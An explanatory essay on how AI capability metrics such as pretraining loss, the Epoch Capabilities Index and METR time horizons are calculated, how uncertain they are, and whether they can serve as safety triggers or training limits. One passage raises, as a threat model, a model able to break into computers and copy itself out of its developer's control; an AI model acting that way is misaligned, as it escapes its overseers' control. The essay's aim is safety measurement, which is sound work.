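# Are steady AI capability trends useful for safety when their link to real outcomes is unknown?

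## What do capability metrics measure, and which link is unknown?

A capability metric is a single number that researchers use to track how able AI models are over time. Some of these metrics have followed fairly regular trends for years, and leading AI companies have begun to propose safety rules based on them. But nobody can yet say which value of such a metric corresponds to which dangerous ability. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, forecast further transformative capabilities as models enter a range of about 0.68 to 0.70 on a scale called log-perplexity. He wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and added that developers may not be testing for them today. Davidmanheim (2026) reprinted the full paragraph in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

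Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly the model, at the end of this stage, predicts text that the developer held back from training, so a lower loss is better. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards, and much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and successful work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied to Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during reinforcement learning, and that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

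Differences on this scale look small. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) includes figures from Pachocki's essay that put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. An OpenAI model started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The drop from the first ChatGPT to new mathematics was therefore about 0.23, and the forecast range begins only about 0.06 lower. A reader couldn't tell from the value 0.76 alone that original mathematics starts there.

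### Why single benchmarks wear out

Researchers use a number this hard to interpret mostly because the easier ones don't stay useful for long. The usual way to measure a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For years the best known was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and professional medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and GPT-3, the largest model tested, got 43.9%. The paper estimates that experts would get about 89.8%, but acknowledges that this figure is partly an educated guess.

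Hendrycks and colleagues thought MMLU would likely remain a useful target for a long time. It lasted longer than two earlier language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, on which models had matched or passed human performance within about a year of each one's release. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be noise. Companies then stopped reporting the score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no MMLU score, but cautions that developers may also leave out a benchmark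 because of its cost or because another is more flattering.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how far apart two equally good models might score by luck. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The paper calculates the standard error with the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so that a few enormous test sets do not dominate the results. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, if the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90%, the index is about 0.78, which the paper classes as high. If the fifth scores 84%,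 the index falls to about 0.05, and the benchmark can still distinguish the top models.

A high index does not always mean that models have solved the test. Five models can also score close together at 30% because none can answer the harder questions, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new training method may spread the scores out again. If the benchmark was a good test of some task, saturation can be good news about models' ability to do that task.

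Of the 60 language benchmarks in that study, 29 had a high or very high index. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that draws on the study, reports that the share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old, so many benchmarks are largely saturated within two years of release. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence for this is weak. Robot benchmarks also saturate quickly. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), which defines saturation more loosely, found that those that were hard when they came out lasted 7 to 21 months.

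No single benchmark covers five or ten years of AI progress. GPT-2 would score zero on today's hardest mathematics tests, and current models would all score near the top on the tests that suited GPT-2. A researcher who looked only at MMLU would conclude that progress nearly stopped in 2024.

Researchers have responded with measures that are meant to last. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, and the research group Epoch AI keeps an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Pretraining loss is measured on text that the model has not seen, so it doesn't require any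 tasks.

These measures last longer, but most are harder to interpret. A score of 86% on MMLU means the model got 86% of a known set of exam questions right. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at about 2.6 on their scale and say it isn't clear what this means. They suggest thinking in jumps the size of the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but acknowledge that it's still hard to know which tasks a model two such jumps better than today's best could do. The time horizon is easier to interpret because it is measured in hours. However, its tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and Lee notes that a lot of human work has none of these properties.

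### From a score to an outcome

Safety decisions are about outcomes outside the test, such as people getting work done, research speeding up, or someone coming to harm. The link is the relation between a capability metric and those outcomes, and it has several steps. A score has to correspond to an ability at a particular task. Then a person has to use that ability, or a developer has to deploy the model as an agent that acts with little supervision, before it affects anything in the world. The outcome also depends on what other people do.

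In computer security, a rise in a capability index may or may not mean that a model has become better at finding holes in software, but this can be tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, mentions a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminal groups and attackers with ties to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence is therefore decent for three of the four steps, including ability and use, but the outcome is still uncertain. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because a defender can run the same model over the same code and repair what it finds.

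With biological weapons, the unknown link is a different one, between a model's test results and whether it would help a real novice get further. In 2025 several developers had test results but still could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. Even a novice with perfect instructions needs materials and equipment, and the report describes how far those barriers still hold as hard to assess. It uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general pattern that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

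When people say that the link is unknown, they can mean two quite different things, and it matters which.

Calling the link unknown may mean that nobody knows what score corresponds to a dangerous ability, even though the metric rises with the ability and a high enough score would mean the ability is present. A householder who has a depth gauge in a nearby river but has never measured the height of the doorstep has the same problem. The gauge's readings are accurate and relevant, but the householder can't tell which one means water will enter the house. Pachocki's forecast makes a similar assumption about pretraining loss, that progress on the scale brings new abilities and people find out which ones when they get there.

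People who call the link unknown may also mean that nobody knows whether the metric tracks the ability at all. In that case, the ability could grow while the metric stays flat. There is already evidence of this for pretraining loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. (Some of the flatness may come from a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which affects the score.) Over the same period, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose about ninetyfold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to the METR estimates that Lee cites. Post-training and more computation at the time of use account for most of the difference, and someone tracking only the loss would have missed it.

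The same pattern appears in models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared such models released at different times but with the same perplexity after pretraining. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

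A capability index catches gains from post-training, so it avoids this fault, but it has a related one. Ho and colleagues assume that one number can represent all of a model's abilities, though they say outright that this is false but convenient. In their own fit, several Claude models do better than their overall scores predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and reject the idea that machines advance along a single line of intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If they are right, two models with equal scores could differ greatly in the ability that a safety team worries about.

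If a metric tracks a dangerous ability and we just don't know the score at which the danger begins, careful tests of each new model will gradually locate that score. Until then, a lower score still means less danger. If the metric doesn't track the ability, a low score is no evidence of safety, and the safety team needs a different measure.

### What people want the numbers for

How much this matters depends on how a capability metric is used, and the paragraph with Pachocki's forecast contains three uses. The first is the forecast that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki also wants developers to have shared norms for testing such models ready by the time anyone first uses them. This second use makes the number a trigger, a value at which a duty such as testing or added protection begins. The third use is a limit, a value that developers agree not to pass until they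 meet a stated condition. Pachocki's condition is a concrete advance in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

Mistakes do more harm in some of these uses than in others. A forecaster who is wrong can revise the forecast next month. A trigger for testing that comes too early leads to some unnecessary tests, but if it comes too late, a dangerous model is released untested. A limit set in the wrong place can hold back harmless work for months or allow the work it was meant to stop. It also gives every developer a motive to improve the measured number without reducing what the model can do.

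One argument for valuing a trend without knowing the link is that safety teams benefit from knowing that something large is coming, and roughly when, even if nobody can name it. People who followed the price of transistors in the 1970s could not have described a smartphone, but they were right to plan for very cheap computing, and they did better than those who waited for a list of products. Pachocki thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression (predicting text and compressing it are mathematically the same problem), so a falling loss would mean more surprises to come. Kaplan has objections to using loss as a limit, but he calls it an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around.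 With even a rough date, a safety team can write tests, tighten security and hire people before the model exists.

The case against relying on the trend is that it predicts loss, while safety researchers need to predict dangerous abilities. Suppose a team wants to know at what loss a model could break into computers and copy itself out of its developer's control. A researcher can extend the line to predict next year's loss, but not whether a model with that loss could do this. The ability could jump suddenly even if the loss falls smoothly, so a smooth line may reassure people who ought to be worried. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, said as soon as OpenAI's chart came out that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on its vertical axis. People connected 0.76 with mathematics only after a model at that level had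 produced it. On this view, the team would learn as much by testing each model as it arrives, and would be less tempted to think that it knew what was coming.

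## How are the main capability metrics calculated?

### Pretraining loss

A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To calculate the loss, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and looks up the probability it gave to each token that really did come next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

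loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token, and so on. The loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1 and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 if it gave each one a probability of ½.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is why the loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or a coin toss at every token, and a loss of 0.80 to a perplexity of about 2.2. If Pachocki's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the forecast range of 0.68 to 0.70 is almost exactly a coin toss. This match means little, because the loss also depends on how the developer splits the text into tokens.

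The program that cuts text into tokens is called a tokenizer, and developers use different ones. Suppose the next word in a text is "Constantinople" and a model gives it a probability of 1 in 16. If the tokenizer treats the word as a single token, the loss on that token is 2.77. Another tokenizer might cut the word into three pieces. The first piece is about as hard to predict as the whole word, and the other two are almost certain to follow it. The total loss is still about 2.77, because the model predicts the word equally well, but the average over three tokens is only 0.92.

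The same thing can reverse the order of two models. Suppose two developers test their models on the same text, which is 1,000 bytes long. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

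Model B is worse on the text as a whole, although it looks clearly better per token. The difference of 8 in the total means that model A gave the whole text a probability about 3,000 times higher (e⁸ is 2,981). Dividing the total by the number of bytes makes the two models comparable, because the text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer the developer uses. Researchers often divide again by 0.693 to get bits per byte, which gives 0.289 for A and 0.300 for B.

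The choice of tokenizer matters a great deal when differences in loss are as small as those in Pachocki's essay. If a new tokenizer split the same text into 10% more tokens and the total loss stayed the same, a loss of 0.76 per token would become 0.69. That drop equals the gap between the model that started to produce new mathematics and the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises. A rule based on a specific loss value therefore has to specify the tokenizer too, or use loss per byte instead.

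Loss per byte depends on the choice of text. Code and legal boilerplate are easier to predict than poetry, so a developer with more code in its test text will report a lower loss. The text also has to be new to the model, since a model that has memorized a passage will predict it very well. Two companies can therefore compare their losses only if they agree on a text that neither has trained on. Outsiders can't easily check the result because they would need the model's probabilities from the end of pretraining, and the leading companies generally release only the post-trained model. The public trend consists mainly of the values OpenAI chose to publish, which fall from about 0.99 to 0.76.

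### Capability indices

An examining board that sets a new paper every year has a problem: if marks go up, the pupils may be better or the paper may be easier. Item response theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this. It estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together, from the full table of who got what right. Ho and colleagues do something similar with AI models in place of the pupils and whole benchmarks in place of the questions. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

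expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The formula gives a score of 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope, which determines how fast scores rise with ability. The slope is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard and shallow if it mixes easy and hard questions.

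On the paper's scale, the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. It predicts 99.8% for a model with an ability of 4 and almost the same for a model with an ability of 5, which is the saturation problem again. This benchmark can only place models with abilities between about 1 and 3, so placing models outside that range requires other benchmarks.

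These other benchmarks are useful because some models have taken both the old ones and the new ones, which links models that have never taken the same test. Suppose that A is an old model and C is a new one, with no test in common. On an old benchmark, A scores 88% and a third model, B, scores 95%. On a new benchmark, B scores 27% and C scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 2 and the old one has a difficulty of 0, the formula puts A's capability at 1.0 and B's at 1.5. B's score of 27% puts the new benchmark's difficulty 0.5 above B's capability, at 2.0, and C's score of 73% then puts C's capability at 2.5. A and C are therefore 1.5 units apart on the same scale.

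This example depends entirely on B, whose score on the old benchmark is close to the ceiling. If B had scored 97% instead of 95%, its estimated ability would be 0.24 higher, at 1.74, and C's would rise by the same amount. A real index needs many models with scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, and the formula has to compare models despite the missing scores.

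A computer finds the values by least squares. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the squared differences between the predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty on large values. The formula fits well where there is plenty of data, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It fits less well on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is almost flat, and the paper suggests that the fit probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

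The scores alone do not fix the scale. If the researchers added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the predictions would stay the same, and they could also double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled the matter by convention. They gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model with an ability of 0 therefore isn't a model with no ability, just as water at 0 °C isn't without heat, and a score of 2 is not twice as good as a score of 1. (Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of progress is a harder question, which the next section takes up.)

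The fit used neither release dates nor computing power, so the trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Among models that set a record when they came out, ability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different scale, so its points are not the paper's units. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 points. Published estimates of the index's slope differ. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, while another estimate is about 16.6 points a year. Both can be right, because the slope depends on the dates covered and the models the line is fitted to.

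The values from the 2025 paper show how large this effect can be. The rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 (1.60) to GPT-5 in August 2025 (2.65) is 0.43 units a year. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 (1.81) instead gives 0.72 a year. These are crude lines through two points each, but the second slope is two thirds higher than the first, while 14 and 16.6 differ by less than a fifth. The slope also depends on the fitting method. A line through only record-setting models will usually differ from a line through all models, and each batch of new scores slightly shifts the old values because the fit estimates everything together. It is hard to tell from a slope whether progress has sped up without knowing which period and models it covers.

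Because the units are hard to interpret, Ho and colleagues also converted the ability scores into time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models for which they had both numbers and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). The estimated horizon in minutes is exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58), which gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5.

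### Time horizons

The time horizon is calculated much like the index, except that the difficulty of each task comes from how long it takes a person, not from the models' scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, given only examples of the result. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

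METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks in the same computer environment as the models. It recorded their screens and offered bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long, rather than the 2.5 hours an ordinary mean would give. This leaves out failed attempts, which made up about half of the attempts on the longer tasks. Where METR had no usable attempt, a researcher or an expert estimated the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in the current, larger set have estimated times.

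Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each run counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers chosen for each model to make its actual passes and failures as probable as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and each task in a family of n is weighted by 1/√n so that a large family doesn't dominate.

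Suppose a model passes 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% on 4-hour tasks. The odds of success are 4 to 1 in favor at 15 minutes and 4 to 1 against at 4 hours. The 50% horizon is halfway between these lengths on a logarithmic scale, at 1 hour, which is four times 15 minutes and a quarter of 4 hours. This is the horizon even though the model attempted no one-hour tasks. Here β equals 1, so the odds of success are h divided by t. The curve predicts success on 94% of 4-minute tasks and 6% of 16-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, was very close to this example, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

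Because the curve has only these two numbers to adjust, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. METR (2026) showed this in March with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 12 hours. Like other models, Opus 4.6 occasionally fails a very easy task. When METR changed the data so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Such effects are largest for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to determine the far end of their curves.

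### What a 50% horizon does not mean

A horizon of 5 hours refers to tasks that take a human 5 hours, though people often take it to mean that a model can work by itself for that long. A model that succeeds at such a task usually finishes several times faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the group's current estimates.

Tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task of that length. METR's page gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. They found that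 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent and METR's kind of curve gave the right chance for each task. Running the same model again on a task it has failed will therefore help less often than you would expect from a 50% chance.

A manager can't hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, either. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limitations, METR pointed out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than the whole current set. Even a few broken tasks would ruin the measurement, because models would always fail them and so never reach 99%.

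METR measured "human time" using people who were skilled but new to the task, like freelancers or recent hires. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintain it. A model with an 8-hour horizon based on contractors' times might therefore save an experienced maintainer an hour or less. METR's horizons also apply mainly to software work, and horizons in other domains can be far longer or shorter.

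### How wide the error bars are

METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is more than eleven times the lower. The note's author, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote of having "no idea whether Claude's 'true' time horizon is 3.5h or 6.5h."

The interval comes from a bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of task families at random from the existing ones, with some drawn more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs within each task, then fits the curve again. It repeats this process many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. This shows how much the result would change if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't account for errors in the human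 times or the possibility that this is the wrong kind of task.

METR (2026) partly tested this in January, when it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models.

| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set | 95% interval, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
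| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The new estimates generally fell within the old intervals, as expected, but GPT-5's estimate rose 55% even though the model had not changed. The interval for Opus 4.5 became much narrower because the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had actual human completion times for only 5 of those 31 tasks, and the times for the rest are estimates.

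Those estimates are rough. In its March analysis, METR compared tasks that had both an estimate and real human times, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest listed times tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%. A few tasks can change a horizon by a similar amount. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because this removed five long research tasks on which it had scored highly.

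Another error makes the published horizons too low. If a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, but METR's method discards this information. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, put the failed attempts back in, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Known errors could therefore shift the published figures by tens of percent in either direction. A safety rule that treated a horizon of 10 hours differently from one of 13 would be responding mostly to noise.

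### The trend in time horizons

The growth rate of horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR's human times were all twice their true length, every horizon would be too, but horizons would still take the same time to double. The models also attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises all their horizons together. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These checks could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the listed times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the measured growth rate would be wrong.

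Kwa and colleagues originally found that the horizon had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) from 2019 to early 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. METR later used an enlarged set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (107 to 161 days), and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these three rates, horizons grow about 3-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Part of the change comes from the tasks and not from the models, since the old set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. A later section discusses how much of the remainder is a real acceleration.

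In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that a forecast made in January 2026 was already much too low. Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a bit in case progress had sped up. Within a few weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had come out with about 5. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, since the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but still considers the forecast too low.

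Opus 4.6 may also be the last leading model whose measured time horizon is very informative. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's history of the chart, from October, ends with that model. If the longest horizon had kept growing from 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 60 hours by December at the rate since 2023, or about 120 hours at the rate since 2024. METR can't distinguish between these with its tasks, because none of them is longer than about 30 hours. In METR's update from late November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

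## Is the steadiness a fact about AI or about the scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line, while METR's time horizons have doubled every few months. People tend to see steady improvement in the index and an explosion in the horizons. Yet Ho and colleagues could roughly convert their scores into horizons with a single formula, so the two charts show largely the same facts. Whether AI progress is steady or speeding up depends on what a given distance on the vertical axis means.

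### Ranks and distances

Places in a race form an ordinal scale. They show that the winner was faster than the runner-up, but not by how much. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal distances mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as much warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so a 4-meter rope is twice as long as a 2-meter one. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C.

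A claim that the rate of AI progress doubled compares differences in score, so it needs at least an interval scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, discussed the same problem in judging teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. If a rise from 15 to 20 doesn't represent the same gain in achievement as a rise from 25 to 30, the choice of scale can determine which teacher looks better. Most big school tests use item response theory, the method behind the capability index, and Ballou found that specialists disagreed about whether it produces an interval scale. Some thought it did, others trusted only the ranking, and some considered the question meaningless.

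Shifting or rescaling all the abilities and difficulties is harmless, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The trouble is that a researcher can also stretch the scale unevenly. Suppose we replace each model's ability with x = e^ability and each benchmark's difficulty with d = e^difficulty. The formula for the expected score then becomes

expected score = xᵃ / (xᵃ + dᵃ), where a is the benchmark's slope

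This gives exactly the same prediction as before for every model on every benchmark, so no test result could ever favor one version over the other. Taking the logarithm of the abilities works too, if we change the formula to match. (Statisticians call the formula that turns ability into a score the link function. It has nothing to do with the link between scores and outcomes.) The three scales disagree about how fast models improved:

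| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, as Ho and colleagues published it | 1.60 | 2.09 | 2.65 | +0.49 | +0.56 |
| e to the power of ability | 4.95 | 8.08 | 14.15 | +3.13 | +6.07 |
| Logarithm of ability | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.97 | +0.27 | +0.24 |

The step to GPT-5 was slightly larger than the one before it on the published scale, almost twice as large on a second scale, and slightly smaller on a third. A trend that is straight on the published scale curves upward on the second and flattens on the third.

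Researchers in school testing have stretched scales this way. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found in six sets of test data that harder questions tended to have steeper slopes, and removed this pattern by stretching the ability scale. One such stretch, whose formula Ballou quotes, turns three equal steps, from 0 to 3 on the original scale, into steps in the proportion 1.42, 2.05 and 2.84. A pupil who had improved steadily on the original scale would now seem to improve twice as fast over the third step as over the first. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring" the original scale.

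Ho and colleagues also tried a link function in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stay flat. It fitted their data as well as the S-shaped curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864). The two curves are similar enough in the middle that swapping them probably changes the trend only a little, but the data don't show which one is right.

The data do fix the distances between pupils if moving to a slightly better pupil always offsets moving to a slightly harder question. One of the conditions Ballou lists is that a question that is harder for one pupil must be harder for all of them. The capability index fails this condition because its benchmarks have different slopes, so which of two benchmarks is harder can depend on the model. For example, if one benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and another has a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.2, a model with an ability of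 1 scores 27% on the first and 3% on the second, while a model with an ability of 3 scores 73% on the first and 92% on the second.

None of this stretching changes the order of the models. GPT-5 is above GPT-4.5 in every row of the table, and a model that set a record on one scale set it on all of them. But "the rate of progress doubled" and "the trend is a straight line" both depend on the assumption that equal steps on the published scale are equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI makes this assumption openly. According to the FAQ for its index, a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and a change in slope means that progress has become faster or slower. Epoch AI also warns in the FAQ that other things people care about may not rise in a straight line with the index.

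### Is human working time an exception?

Critics of progress charts call this the y-axis problem, and it affects ordinary benchmarks as well. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions on a chemistry benchmark include the same kind of diagram, and a new model is the first that can read it. The best score could rise by up to 30 points. If only five questions had included the diagram, the same ability would add at most five. Combining many benchmarks may not cancel these distortions, because their authors all tend to write questions that the best current models can almost answer.

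Some of these critics make an exception for metrics whose units mean something outside the test, such as the money an agent earns, the time people save by using a model, or the human working time used in METR's time horizons. Hours have a true zero, and a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task regardless of the curve fitted to the data. Other critics reject the exception for time horizons, and they are at least partly right.

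A model's time horizon is measured in the hours people need for a task, so it isn't a direct measure of the model's ability. The longest horizon went from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have added more ability than all the AI research before it, which is hard to believe. More likely, the time people need rises much faster than the difficulty of the task. A professor might write out a proof in ten minutes that would take a good undergraduate a week, and we wouldn't conclude that the professor is hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human times work like this, steady growth in a model's ability would show up as exponential growth in its time horizon, partly because of how human times rise with difficulty.

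The growth rate can also depend on whose time METR counts. Suppose experts need half as long as METR's contractors on a one-hour task but only a quarter as long on a 16-hour task, because experience matters more in long projects. A rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in contractors' time is four doublings, but in experts' time it is a rise from half an hour to 4 hours, which is three.

Other conventions mostly affect the level. METR fitted a range of reasonable success curves to the results for Opus 4.6, and its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* changes the definition more drastically. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses that of humans, who also fail more often on longer tasks. This gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, which falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people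 would do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks. However, the estimated date at which models reach human level moves only from early to late 2026.

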